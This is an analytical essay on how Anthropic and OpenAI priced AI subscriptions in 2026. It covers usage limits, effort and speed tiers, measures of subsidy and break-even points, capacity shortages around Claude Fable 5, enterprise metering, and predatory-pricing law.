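In March 2026, Smolin described Anthropic's paid plans as offering everyone the same family of models but different amounts of computation. This was close to a pure menu of token budgets, with the expected discount for heavy users. Anthropic's *How much does the Max plan cost?* listed five times Pro's usage for $100 and twenty times for $200, so a Pro-sized allowance cost $20 on the smaller Max plan and $10 on the larger one.

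By December the advertised prices and limits no longer showed a discount on larger plans. The weekly limits on Pro, Max and Ultra now rise in proportion to the monthly fees, so a Pro-sized allowance costs $20 on every plan. The comparison with the earlier plans is rough, because the earlier multiples may not have applied to the weekly limit. The larger plans instead offer heavy users extras, such as API credits and priority access when traffic is high.

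Anthropic still separates its plans mostly by usage allowance, but since July it has also separated Pro from Max by which models they include. This separation is less strict than in the two-user example because a Pro subscriber can still use Fable by buying credits. Pro with credits therefore works as a two-part tariff.

OpenAI's plans differ in both how much use they allow and which models they include. Pro allows more use than Plus and also makes Astra available in ordinary chat. Some of OpenAI's restrictions are firmer than Anthropic's. Ultrafast, the fastest service for Astra, comes only with the $500 plan, and OpenAI said at launch that subscribers on the $100 and $200 plans could not unlock it by buying credits.

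The two-user example suggests one reason why OpenAI includes some flagship use for $20 and Anthropic does not. Withholding the best model costs a seller more when it has many light users who care about quality, and OpenAI depends more on consumers. According to slides by Bergemann and colleagues, consumers accounted for about 75 percent of OpenAI's revenue in late 2024 and 10 to 15 percent of Anthropic's in May 2025. Those figures are old, though, and a difference in spare computing capacity could explain the companies' different $20 offers equally well.

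The plans on sale broadly resemble those in the theory, but this is weak evidence that the theory is right. Bergemann and colleagues built their model with OpenAI's existing prices in mind, and many theories would predict that customers who pay more get more. Their basic model also has a single seller, although the revised paper adds competition from open-weight models. A proper test would need data on the sellers' costs and on how customers moved between plans when the terms changed.

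### Where limited capacity explains more

In July 2026 Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions and sell it only at API prices, but it later dropped the plan. This would have been a strange way to sort customers. In the two-user example, the company profits by making the large plan better than the small one, and removing the flagship model from both would only have reduced what heavy users were willing to pay. The software developer Willison (2026) asked in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* why anyone would spend $100 or $200 a month on a plan without Anthropic's best model. Willison attributed the original plan to worries about computing capacity and its reversal mainly to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol.

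Other reports from that month also suggest that capacity was a factor. Android Authority (2026) reported that over several days Anthropic withdrew Fable, restored it and repeatedly extended free access, and that the company blamed unexpectedly high demand. Max subscribers kept the model in the end but could use less of it. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*, their limits fell by a third when a temporary bonus ended, on top of the cap on Fable's share. Including Fable at $100 but not at $20 would make sense for a seller that wanted to sort its customers, but also for one that was short of chips.

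The length of the period a usage limit covers is a better clue to why a company sets it. A monthly allowance would be enough to separate light users from heavy ones, so a company that only wanted to sort its customers would have no reason to impose a limit every five hours. Short periods do help spread the load on the hardware. But once such a limit exists, a company can also sell plans that relax or remove it. Anthropic, for example, has removed the five-hour limit for verified accounts on its Ultra plan.

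Sudden changes in allowances are also hard to explain by sorting. On September 29, OpenAI reopened its $200 plan to new subscribers with a smaller allowance and told existing subscribers that theirs would shrink a month later. On October 29, it cancelled the cut and doubled the Work and Codex allowances on the $100 and $500 plans. Customers' willingness to pay probably did not change that much in a month. OpenAI's computing supply or its rivals' offers may have, but the company gave no reason in its release notes.

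### Effort and speed as hidden versions

Some restrictions save little computation, and these look much more like versioning. When ChatGPT used GPT-5.5, Plus subscribers could choose between Standard and Extended thinking, but OpenAI reserved the Heavy and Light settings for Pro. Heavy reasoned more deeply, so it presumably cost more to serve. Light was the quickest of the four and probably used less computation than Standard, so limited capacity poorly explains why OpenAI kept it from Plus subscribers.

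OpenAI divides its current plans in a similar way. Plus subscribers can use GPT-6 Sol at Medium and High effort but not at Extra High, which OpenAI includes in Pro and Business. The expense of serving Extra High is unlikely to be the main reason for leaving it out of Plus, since Business costs only $5 more per user, or the same if billed annually. OpenAI could also limit computation by letting Plus subscribers use their allowance on fewer, longer answers.

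Bergemann and colleagues' model covers versions of this kind because it treats different amounts of reasoning per task as different levels of quality. Customers may find these versions hard to recognise. According to OpenAI's help pages, "GPT-6" in ChatGPT's model menu means GPT-6 Sol at every setting up to Extra High and GPT-6 Astra at the Pro setting. So two people who have both selected GPT-6 may be using different models.

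The same model can produce quite different work at different settings. OpenRouter lists GPT-6 Astra Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-6 Astra, at the same price per token, but set to reason for much longer, so a typical request costs several times as much. The quality subscribers get can also change during the week. When those on the $200 plan use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT automatically switches them to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium effort.

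The names of the settings are also an unreliable guide. The Decoder reported that Vaibhav Srivastav, an OpenAI employee, said the levels of GPT-5.6 Sol did not correspond to those of GPT-5.5 and advised people switching to start one level lower. At the Ultra level, several copies of the model work on different parts of a task at once.

Many people never change how much reasoning a model does, so the default matters. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) models a seller that sets a price per token and a default amount of reasoning, and a user who can accept the default, change it or leave. Each extra token of reasoning improves accuracy by less than the one before, so a user who customises adds reasoning until the gain is no longer worth the price and the wait. In the paper's formula, someone who values a correct answer twice as much buys enough extra reasoning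 to halve the remaining gap to the AI model's best possible accuracy.

Gundogan and colleagues found that the default setting affects how much reasoning people get only if they value the convenience of leaving it alone. Otherwise, they end up with the amount they would have chosen anyway. Their model assumes that users know how accuracy improves with effort, which few ChatGPT subscribers could, so real defaults probably matter more than it predicts. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI changed the default for Plus subscribers from Extended to Standard, so those who did not touch the setting got less reasoning for the same $20.

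Sellers can also offer the same model at different speeds. In the classic case of versioning, a seller deliberately makes one version of a product worse, for example by slowing it down, so that it can charge more for the other. McDougall and Sankaralingam argue that AI companies don't need to do this. Chips process more text in total when they handle requests in large batches, but each customer then waits longer, so slower service costs less to provide. Customers in a hurry pay for faster hardware and smaller batches, and the rest choose the cheaper service.

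The two researchers, one of whom also works for Nvidia, ran simulations based on two generations of Nvidia chips. In these simulations, offering two speeds raised profit by 26 to 66 percent over the best single speed, but only when the cost of hardware was large relative to the value of a request. When customers valued each request very highly, the faster chips suited everyone, so one speed was enough.

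Faster service can cost much more. Anthropic charges double for a mode that runs Opus 5.5 up to 2.5 times as fast. OpenAI's Ultrafast service costs six times the standard rate on the API and uses up the $500 plan's allowance eight times as fast. OpenRouter's customers rarely pay for speed on Astra Pro. Standard service accounted for 99.5 percent of the tokens, and the Fast service for 0.3 percent. Fast responses began sooner than those from the cheaper Flex service (after 3.1 seconds rather than 5.4), but the text then arrived more slowly, at 22 tokens a second rather than 112. So few people used either service that these speeds may not be typical.

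Speed settings affect how long people wait for an answer, but effort settings affect its quality, sometimes by more than the difference between two models. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 scored below the cheaper Opus 5 on the Artificial Analysis index at some effort settings and above it at others. Someone who uses Fable at its lowest setting may therefore get worse answers than someone who uses Opus, even though the Fable user would appear to have the better AI in a survey of which models people use.

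## When a subscription is subsidised, and by how much

Subscribers can often use far more of a model than their monthly fee would buy at list prices. The seller doesn't necessarily lose money on such a plan, although many people call the difference a subsidy. Anyone who calls a plan subsidised has to say which cost the fee doesn't cover.

### Three measures of subsidy

The easiest way to measure the subsidy is to compare the subscription price with API list prices. If a subscriber pays $200 a month and uses tokens that would cost $400 on the API, the subsidy is the $200 the subscriber saves. The company's loss, if any, is smaller, because list prices include its profit on API sales.

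Marginal serving cost excludes that profit. If computation costs 25 cents per dollar of API sales, the company spends $100 to serve the $400 of use and makes $100 on the subscriber. Full cost also includes a share of what the company spends on training, research and staff. If that share is $150, the company loses $50 on the same subscriber. The table adds a heavier user of the same plan.

| Measure of cost | Light subscriber: cost | Gain or loss on the $200 fee | Heavy subscriber: cost | Gain or loss on the $200 fee |
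|---|---|---|---|---|
| List price | $400 | −$200 | $2,000 | −$1,800 |
| Marginal serving cost | $100 | +$100 | $500 | −$300 |
| Full cost | $250 | −$50 | $650 | −$450 |

The $150 figure depends on an accounting choice. Training a model costs the same however many people subscribe, and a company could allocate that cost by subscriber, revenue or tokens, with a different result each time.

The marginal cost of serving a model is also hard to estimate. According to the financial data firm PitchBook (2026), a chip processes a prompt in one pass but generates the answer one token at a time, fetching the whole model from memory for each token. Batching lets many customers' requests share each fetch, so the cost of a token depends on how many requests the hardware is handling at once.

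The subsidy also depends on whether the company has chips to spare. Anthropic typically contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) compares this to an airline leasing aircraft, which must be paid for whether or not the seats are full. When chips would otherwise sit idle, one more subscriber costs very little. When they are busy, the company has to rent more or turn away an API customer. If it turns one away, the true cost of the subscriber is close to the list price of the lost API sale. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts.

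### What SemiAnalysis measured

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, has published the best-known measurements of what subscription use would cost at API list prices. In June 2026 it bought one of each subscription from Anthropic and OpenAI, ran long coding tasks until it reached the weekly limits, and calculated the API cost of the tokens. It found that a $200 plan allowed roughly $8,000 of use a month from Anthropic and as much as $14,000 from OpenAI, or about 40 and up to 70 times the fee. The usual rule of thumb had been about $2,000, according to Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'*.

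These figures are maximums, which a subscriber reaches only by hitting the limit week after week. That means running agents for much of the day. The figures also come only from long coding sessions, in which a model rereads a great deal of stored text.

A second study, in October, showed how much that matters. *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI* (Megalaa, Kan and Patel, 2026) treats a plan as a budget of credits that is hidden from subscribers, who see only a meter that runs from 0 to 100 percent. The SemiAnalysis team sent repeated requests that used as much as possible of one type of token, such as output, and as little as possible of the others, and recorded how far the meter moved. They repeated this for each model and token type to work out how quickly each uses up credits.

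The rates differed a good deal from the ratios between API prices, so a plan's value depends on how it is used. Suppose a plan has a weekly allowance of 100 credits. A million output tokens uses 10 credits and costs $50 on the API, while a million cache reads uses a tenth of a credit and costs $1. The whole allowance would then cover either 10 million output tokens, worth $500, or a billion cache reads, worth $1,000. Real work falls somewhere between, and another model would have other rates. Megalaa and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to put a dollar value on a plan without naming the model and the workload.

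A change in list prices can also change a plan's API-equivalent value, even if the plan stays the same. A billion cache reads cost $1,000 at Claude Fable 5's list price and $200 at Fable 5.2's. If a subscriber's allowance of cache reads stayed the same between June and November, its measured value would have fallen by four fifths, with no loss to the subscriber and no saving in computation for Anthropic.

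The order of the two companies reversed between the studies. In June the ceiling on OpenAI's $200 plan was 1.75 times as high as Anthropic's, but in October Anthropic's subscriptions offered more than five times the value of OpenAI's. OpenAI had halved the allowance on its $200 plan between the two studies, but that explains only a small part of the nearly ninefold change in the ratio. New models, other changes to the limits and the new method must account for the rest. Both companies have changed their terms since, so neither study gives a reliable value for the plans on sale in December.

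### The break-even point

To get from API-equivalent value to profit or loss, one needs to know how much of the allowance people use and what it costs to serve. Let P be the monthly fee and V the API-equivalent value of the plan if a subscriber uses all of it. Let u be the average utilisation, or the share of V that subscribers actually use. The API gross margin, g, is the share of API revenue left after the cost of serving. The average subscriber then uses uV at list prices, which costs the company uV(1 − g). The plan covers its serving cost as long as this is less than P, or

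u < P / (V(1 − g)).

With a $200 fee, an $8,000 ceiling and a 75 percent gross margin, a plan breaks even when the subscriber uses 10 percent of the ceiling (200 / (8,000 × 0.25)). OpenAI's plan, with a $14,000 ceiling, breaks even at 5.7 percent. SemiAnalysis's published figures imply the same 75 percent margin. TechSpot reported SemiAnalysis's break-even points for the $20 and $100 plans as about 20 percent at Anthropic and 11.4 percent at OpenAI, which correspond to ceilings of 20 and 35 times the fee.

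The 75 percent is an assumption, and the result is very sensitive to it.

| API gross margin | Anthropic, $200 plan | OpenAI, $200 plan | Anthropic, $20 and $100 plans | OpenAI, $20 and $100 plans | Break-even use of any $200 plan, at list prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 4.5% | 2.6% | 8.9% | 5.1% | $357 |
| 60% | 6.3% | 3.6% | 12.5% | 7.1% | $500 |
| 75% | 10% | 5.7% | 20% | 11.4% | $800 |
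| 90% | 25% | 14.3% | 50% | 28.6% | $2,000 |

The break-even point rises fourfold as the API margin increases from 60 to 90 percent. A subscriber who used their full allowance would still lose the company money at any margin in that range. If every subscriber did so, Anthropic's $200 plan would break even only at an API margin of 97.5 percent.

The last column is the same for both companies because it doesn't depend on the ceiling. At a margin of 75 percent, either $200 plan breaks even when the average subscriber uses $800 worth of tokens. OpenAI's higher ceiling in June would have made its plan more expensive to run only if subscribers had used the extra allowance, so the $8,000 and $14,000 figures alone are poor evidence of losses.

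Outsiders do not know the real margin. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives no token volumes or cost per token. Strauss and O'Reilly criticise this omission and want American regulators to require both figures, much as oil companies have to report their output and cost per barrel. Before the filing became public, PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's gross margin for the second quarter at about 44 percent. That estimate covers the whole company, including subscriptions, so the margin on API sales alone was probably higher.

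The filing gives a rough minimum for the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. In the second quarter Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Even if all of that $5.6 billion, which includes training, had gone on serving customers, 52 percent of revenue would have been left. The same calculation for the third quarter gives 42 percent. Other serving costs, such as customer support, would lower these figures, and *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, warns that the ratio of revenue to computing costs does not establish a gross margin. Still, these figures make the top row of the table look pessimistic for API sales.

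Average utilisation is just as poorly known, and the little evidence available is mixed. In May, Willison added up 30 days of his work with coding agents on two $100 plans (*I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, 2026). His usage came to $1,200 at Anthropic's list prices and another $980 at OpenAI's. If the companies earn a 75 percent margin on list prices, serving him would have cost them about $545, against $200 in fees. At a 90 percent margin it would have cost $218, which the fees would nearly have covered. Willison says he is a moderately heavy user who does not run agents around the clock.

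Most office workers use much less. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the filing that Claude Enterprise users who do not write code spend an average of under $75 a month. If all of that were for usage at list prices, with a 75 percent margin, serving each user would cost less than $19 a month, which even a $20 plan would cover. However, Enterprise customers pay for what they use, so they have a reason to economise that people on a flat fee do not. The people who choose a $200 plan are also likely to be those with the most work for Claude.

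### Subscriptions as a share of Anthropic's business

Megalaa and colleagues also modelled Anthropic's finances. They estimate that subscriptions bring in 10 percent of revenue but can take up over 40 percent of inference compute, the computation used to answer requests. They call these numbers rough. Unlike the meter readings, these estimates depend on assumptions about how much subscribers use and how much computation each model needs. If they are right, an hour of chip time spent on subscribers brings in a sixth as much revenue as an hour spent on other customers.

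The share of revenue that comes from subscriptions is uncertain. Sacra puts subscriptions at $6.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 21 percent of revenue. Its figure may differ from the other estimate because only one of them includes business seats, or because they cover different periods.

Whether Anthropic's subscriptions cover their serving cost can depend on whether they bring in 10 or 21 percent of its revenue, and both shares are credible published figures. Suppose the rest of the business has a gross margin of 75 percent and uses 60 percent of the inference compute. If subscribers pay $10 of every $100 in revenue, other customers pay $90 and cost $22.50 to serve. The remaining 40 percent of the compute then costs $15, so Anthropic loses $5 on subscribers. If subscribers pay $21 instead, serving them costs about $13, which leaves about $8. This second calculation may be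 too favourable, since a broader definition of subscriptions would add computation as well as revenue.

### Who pays for the heavy users

Light subscribers pay for part of the subsidy. Suppose twenty people have Anthropic's $200 plan as it was in June, again with a margin of 75 percent. Nineteen use 3 percent of the allowance, which costs $60 each to serve, and one uses all of it, which costs $2,000. They pay $4,000 and cost $3,140, so the company makes money. With nine light users and one heavy user, the fees are $2,000 and the cost is $2,540, so it loses money. The plan's profit therefore depends on how many people pay for an allowance they barely use. On ChatGPT, subscribers' fees also help support free use, since only about 50 million of its more than 900 million weekly users had a paid consumer plan in February.

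Companies that buy by the token pay much more than individual subscribers for the same work. Willison found that both Anthropic and OpenAI had moved Enterprise customers to API prices by April 2026. His month of Claude work would have cost a firm about $1,220 on an Enterprise seat, compared with $100 on the individual plan. Negotiated discounts may narrow the gap.

Profit on API sales lets a company run its subscriptions at a loss without asking investors for more money, and subscribers add to the demand for chips that makes extra capacity expensive for everyone. These links don't necessarily mean that each Enterprise customer pays extra because of subscribers. A company that stopped selling plans would have no obvious reason to cut its API prices, which depend on what businesses will pay and what rivals charge.

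How much investors contribute differs between the companies. Anthropic had revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and an operating loss of $1.3 billion, or about 4 cents for every dollar of sales. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, after a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations with shares. Its operations generated a net $6.6 billion in cash over the nine months. Its net loss of $104 billion is no guide to pricing, because $94.3 billion of it reflects the rising value of shares that Anthropic owes to holders of its convertible notes and similar contracts. If subscriptions did not cover their full cost in 2026, other customers made up most of the difference.

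Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, based on a leaked statement that the *Financial Times* verified. Customers' payments covered 38% of these costs, and investors and lenders funded the rest. The costs include training and free users, so the loss does not show that paid plans brought in less than they cost to serve.

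Anthropic's investors face a different risk, that of paying for capacity that goes unused if demand is lower than expected. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, of which $69.8 billion is due within a year of September 2026.

### Why a company might sell below cost

A subscriber who loses the company money may bring in a profitable customer. Suppose twenty programmers each cost a company $50 a month more than they pay, for a total loss of $6,000 over six months. If one of them persuades an employer to spend $1,000 a month on the API, the company earns $750 a month at a 75 percent margin and recovers the loss in eight months. Sacra reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention is about 900 percent, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Nobody has published how many of those customers started with someone's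 personal subscription.

Generous limits are also cheap marketing, because customers value the extra tokens at list price while the company pays only the cost of serving them. At the same margin, $1,000 worth of extra tokens costs the company $250. Megalaa and colleagues attribute part of a recent surge in Codex use to goodwill from OpenAI's free resets of subscribers' limits. They add that this forced Anthropic to withdraw several planned cuts to its own limits.

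Habit is a fairly weak reason to subsidise subscriptions, because the loyalty it creates may last only a few months. Moving to a rival is a nuisance once people have built up instructions, connections to other software and a feel for how a particular model works. Yet Sacra notes that companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI, shifting work between them as new models appear, and Willison paid for both at once.

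Heavy users also give useful feedback, though its monetary value is hard to estimate. They try long and unusual tasks, find faults early and complain about them in public, which helps a company improve its agents before large customers depend on them.

Finally, a company may expect its costs to fall. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall*, SemiAnalysis predicted in June that companies could soon profitably serve models as good as Claude Opus 4.8 for $20 a month, but that the newest models would remain much more expensive to run. A loss on today's subscribers would then be temporary if they were content to keep using today's model, but the company may never see the saving if they expect each new flagship at the same fee.

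### Is it predatory pricing?

Selling below cost to drive out competitors and raise prices later is predatory pricing, which competition law forbids in some circumstances. Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco* (1993), a plaintiff must prove that the seller's prices were below an appropriate measure of its own costs and that it had a realistic prospect of recouping its losses later. The Court did not settle which measure is appropriate, but American courts have mostly used average variable cost, which is the total of the costs that rise with output, divided by the number of units produced.

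For an AI plan, that is close to the average cost of serving a subscriber. A $14,000 usage ceiling at list prices would not prove that a plan is priced below this cost. Nor would a failure to cover training, which a court would probably treat as a fixed cost. The plaintiff would need the average utilisation and the real serving cost, which the companies do not disclose.

European Union law on predatory pricing applies only to dominant companies but is stricter with them. In *AKZO* (1991) the Court of Justice presumed that prices below average variable cost are abusive. Prices above that level but below average total cost are abusive if they are part of a plan to eliminate a competitor. In *France Télécom* (2009) the Court confirmed that the authorities do not have to prove that the company could recoup its losses. Pricing below average total cost could therefore be abusive in Europe if one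 of these companies were dominant and there were evidence of such a plan.

The usual reply is that the rivals are too well funded to drive out. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, and Google can pay for Gemini out of its other businesses. Meta, SpaceXAI and the Chinese companies Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai sell subscriptions too. A company that outlasted some of these rivals and then raised its prices would still face many sellers of open-weight models. This makes recoupment hard to prove, and an American case by one large AI developer against another would probably fail for that reason alone.

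The reply is less convincing for smaller companies that build their products on another company's model. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, buys models from Anthropic and competes with Anthropic's own Claude Code. If it paid list prices, Cursor would pay $1,200 for the month of Claude use that Willison got from Anthropic for $100. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze. European courts treat it as a possible abuse in its own right, but in *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009) the US Supreme Court refused to do so where the seller has no duty to deal with its rival and its retail price is not predatory. Cursor has reduced its dependence on suppliers by building its own model, Composer 2.5, on an open-weight model from Moonshot.

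## How scarce computing power reaches the customer

An AI company that runs short of computing power can rent more chips at a high price or turn work away. Both cost money, and the company has to decide how much of that cost to absorb. Pass-through is the share of a change in cost that reaches customers, as a higher price or as less use for the same price.

If a $100 plan allows 100 long tasks a month, a subscriber who uses the whole allowance pays $1 a task. If the cost of serving each task then rises from 50 cents to 70 and the company cuts the limit to 90 tasks, that subscriber pays $1.11 a task, so the company has passed on 11 of the 20 cents. Another subscriber, who runs 40 tasks a month, is unaffected. Raising the fee to $111 instead would have cost the first subscriber the same per task but charged the second $11 more a month.

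Companies rarely raise the list price of a model already on sale, so scarcity usually reaches customers in other ways. A company can tighten a usage limit, or replace a flat fee with metering, which means charging for measured use. It can have a cheaper model answer, as ChatGPT does when subscribers on the $200 plan run out of GPT-6 Pro. (When an Opus model answers a flagged request to Claude Fable, the reason is safety, not a shortage of chips.)

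Providers can also save money by having each chip handle more requests at once, which slows each response. One subscriber quoted in TokenPlans' *The allowance wall* (2026), a review of online complaints about AI plans, said that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash ran at about 30 tokens a second, compared with about 100 for GLM 5.3. A single complaint can't establish that Z.ai was short of chips. OpenAI openly sells faster service through its Fast mode, which uses up a subscriber's allowance 2.5 times as quickly as the standard mode.

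Subscribers may not know that a limit has changed. Megalaa and colleagues point out that a company can shrink a plan without announcing it, by changing how many hidden credits each kind of token uses. OpenAI once advertised its $100 and $200 plans as offering five and twenty times the usage of Plus, but later removed those multiples from its pricing page. In November it told subscribers by email that it had been counting too little usage for some requests to GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Gupta (2026), in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*, reports that the email gave no figures and that subscribers reached their limits sooner for the same fee after the correction.

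### Why a flat fee needs a limit

On a flat fee, another request costs the subscriber nothing, so people keep asking until the next answer is barely worth the wait. If demand exceeds the available computing power, raising the fee does little to reduce usage, because the fee affects how many people subscribe, not how much each one uses. A higher fee also tends to drive away the people who use the plan least.

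A plan might have 900 light users, who each want 20 tasks a month, and 100 heavy users, who each want 500. Together they want 68,000 tasks, but the company has chips for only 50,000. If a higher fee drove away a third of the light users, the company would lose 300 customers but cut demand by only 6,000 tasks, leaving it 12,000 short. A monthly limit of 320 tasks per subscriber would remove the whole shortfall. The light users would still get the 18,000 tasks they want, and the heavy users would get the other 32,000.

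A usage limit applies regardless of what a task is worth. A heavy user who has reached a limit of 320 tasks can't run another, even if it would save a day's work, while a light user can still ask an idle question. Usage credits partly solve this problem because the heavy user can pay to run the valuable task.

### The hidden price of a chip

When a company uses a busy chip to serve subscribers, it gives up what the chip could have earned from other work, such as the list price of an API request. This opportunity cost acts as a price even though nobody bills the company for it, and it falls when chips stand idle.

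In rough figures for SemiAnalysis, Megalaa and colleagues estimate that subscriptions lower Anthropic's average revenue per megawatt of computing by about $36 million. If subscriptions account for 10 percent of revenue and 40 percent of inference compute, Anthropic earns about $18 million per megawatt from subscribers and $108 million per megawatt from other customers.

Anthropic could therefore earn an extra $90 million by moving one megawatt from subscribers to API customers, if enough API customers were waiting to buy at current prices. Otherwise, the best alternative use might be training or research, whose value is much harder to estimate. Willison wondered in July whether Anthropic would have to cut back on training to find enough chips for Fable. The company can also relieve a shortage by renting chips at higher short-term prices, as it did in the third quarter. When chips are available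 to rent, a company doesn't need to value an hour on its own chips above the rental price.

### Claude Fable 5 on subscription plans

Anthropic changed subscribers' access to Claude Fable 5 five times in the six weeks after its launch. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic made the model fully available to customers who paid by the token. It expected demand to be "very high, and difficult to predict", so it promised to include Fable in Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans only through June 22. After that, subscribers would need usage credits. Anthropic said it would extend the period if it could, and that it aimed to make Fable a standard part of its plans once it had enough capacity.

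Subscribers got about three of the promised fourteen days. On June 12, Anthropic suspended the model for everyone, including API customers, to comply with new US export controls. It restored access on July 1 with a restriction that was not in the June terms. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), subscribers could spend up to half of their weekly limit on Fable through July 7 and would then need credits to use it.

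Hours before that deadline, and after a backlash, Anthropic moved it to July 12, as Android Authority's *Claude Fable 5 promotion extended after backlash over early cutoff* (2026) reported. Anthropic then moved it again, to July 19, and kept the weekly limits on Claude Code 50 percent above normal until the same date, according to the announcement Willison (2026) quotes. Accounts written earlier in July therefore give outdated deadlines. Anthropic's support page puts the end of the promotion just before midnight, Pacific time, on July 19.

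From July 20 Anthropic treated its subscribers differently according to how much they paid.

| Dates in 2026 | Pro plans and standard Team seats | Max plans and premium Team seats | API and usage-billed Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9–12 | Included | Included | $10 input / $50 output |
| June 12–30 | Suspended | Suspended | Suspended |
| July 1–19 | Up to half of the weekly limit | Up to half of the weekly limit | $10 / $50 |
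| From July 20 | Usage credits only, with a one-time $100 credit | Up to half of a smaller weekly limit | $10 / $50 |

Some employees of large firms lost their included access earlier. The launch terms had covered all seat-based Enterprise plans, an older kind of contract, but the July promotion left out standard seats on those plans, according to Outlook Business. People with standard seats could use Fable only if their employer let them use credits, and they never received the $100.

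The $100 credit paid for only two typical deep programming tasks. *Claude Fable 5* (2026), a blog post about the model's cost, describes such a task as using 15 million cache reads, 1 million tokens of fresh input and 400,000 of output, which cost $45 at the July prices. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion*, subscribers had to claim the credit by August 2 and spend it by September 17. Teams received $100 for each standard seat up to a maximum of $2,500, so a team with 100 standard seats got only $25 a seat.

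A Pro subscriber who wanted more could pay for each task or spend another $80 a month on Max. At $45 each, two deep tasks a month cost more than the upgrade, so Max was cheaper as long as its allowance covered them. The same blog post describes a subscriber to the $200 plan who used 73 percent of the allowance for a five-hour window on three Fable tasks during the July promotion, one of which never finished. On July 20 the weekly limit on Max returned to its normal level, a third below the temporary one.

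Anthropic applied the same terms to Fable 5.1 and 5.2 but gave no $100 credit for either. After the launch of 5.2, it offered extra Fable usage on eligible paid plans for a limited time. Paying by the token had become cheaper by then. At Fable 5.2's prices, the task in the blog post would cost $27 if it used the same number of tokens, and a Pro subscriber could run nearly three such tasks a month before Max became cheaper.

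Limited capacity explains the early part of this history well. Anthropic had warned that capacity would be limited before anyone had used Fable. The capacity restrictions applied only to customers who paid a flat fee, while those who paid list prices could use the model whenever it was on sale. In July the company admitted that demand had been hard to manage and said it was investing in more capacity, The Decoder reported.

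A shortage explains the later part less well. Anthropic had spoken of restoring Fable to its subscriptions when it had the capacity, but in December, five months and two versions later, the $20 plan still did not include it. A shortage could have lasted that long, since each new model attracts new demand. But Anthropic could have given Pro subscribers a very small Fable allowance without using many chips, much as OpenAI gives Plus subscribers a few messages to Astra. It did not, which suggests that it also wanted to give people a reason to upgrade.

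### From seats to metered use in large firms

Anthropic had already moved its largest customers from flat fees to charges based on usage. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* reports that under the old Enterprise terms, a firm paid $200 a month for a premium seat and $40 for a standard one, and typically got 10 to 15 percent off API prices. The new terms lowered the seat fee to $20 for technical staff and $10 for everyone else, removed the discount and charged separately for every token. Forrester dates the announcement to May 2026, although Willison had found Enterprise customers paying API prices by April.

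A firm's bill now depends mostly on a few heavy users. A firm with 20 programmers on premium seats and 80 other employees on standard ones used to pay $7,200 a month. Under the new terms, the seats cost $1,200, so the firm saves money as long as its staff use less than $6,000 worth of tokens. Willison used $1,200 worth in a month at list prices, and five programmers who each did the same would reach that amount. If all 20 did, the bill would be $25,200, before counting the other employees' tokens. The old plans had usage limits, though, so the firm could not have got all that work for $7,200.

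According to Forrester, the flat fee worked only while most employees used a small part of what they had paid for. Software agents and automated scripts can use far more than a person typing questions. Some of that automated use now draws on a separate monthly credit that expires if the customer doesn't spend it. Once the credit is spent, the firm pays API prices or the software stops until the next month. Forrester's clients complained that the change removed much of what had made Claude Code attractive, and that Anthropic had presented it as a benefit even though it would cost heavy users more.

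This change has less to do with a shortage of computing power than the Fable restrictions do. Even a company with idle chips would lose money on a flat fee if a few customers ran agents all day and serving them cost more than all customers paid. Metering removes that risk whether or not computing power is scarce. It also passes on price cuts automatically. When the price of Fable fell by 20 percent in November, metered firms paid less from their first request to the new version, while subscribers gained only if Anthropic changed their allowance.

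OpenAI tried charging smaller organisations by usage, then partly withdrew the option. In April it introduced Codex-only seats with no fixed fee or rate limits, billed by the token. OpenAI's *Codex now offers pay-as-you-go pricing for teams* (2026) presented these seats as a way for small groups to begin trials. From June 24, OpenAI stopped offering new Codex-only seats on Business plans, but existing customers kept theirs.

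### Copilot and Cursor

GitHub Copilot and Cursor sell programming tools that run largely on other companies' models. They pay for each token from those models, so every extra request adds to their bill. Unlike Anthropic, they cannot serve requests on their own chips during idle hours, so charging a flat fee exposes them more directly to the cost of heavy use.

In June 2025, Cursor replaced its monthly quota of 500 fast requests with $20 worth of use at API prices. It explained that the hardest requests had come to cost about ten times as much as simple ones. A few weeks later, it apologised for how it had introduced the change and offered refunds for unexpected charges. By October 2026, Copilot subscribers were also spending credits.

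Some of the complaints TokenPlans collected that autumn are about how quickly such allowances run out. A Copilot subscriber said that two requests to Claude Sonnet 5.5 at the highest effort had used up a month's allowance and almost $8 more. Someone on Cursor's $200 plan reported spending about 21 percent of a month's quota on one small change with Opus 5.5. TokenPlans found the same pattern in several communities, where people were using the most expensive models on a dollar allowance charged at API rates. It warns that these are the loudest customers and not a representative sample.

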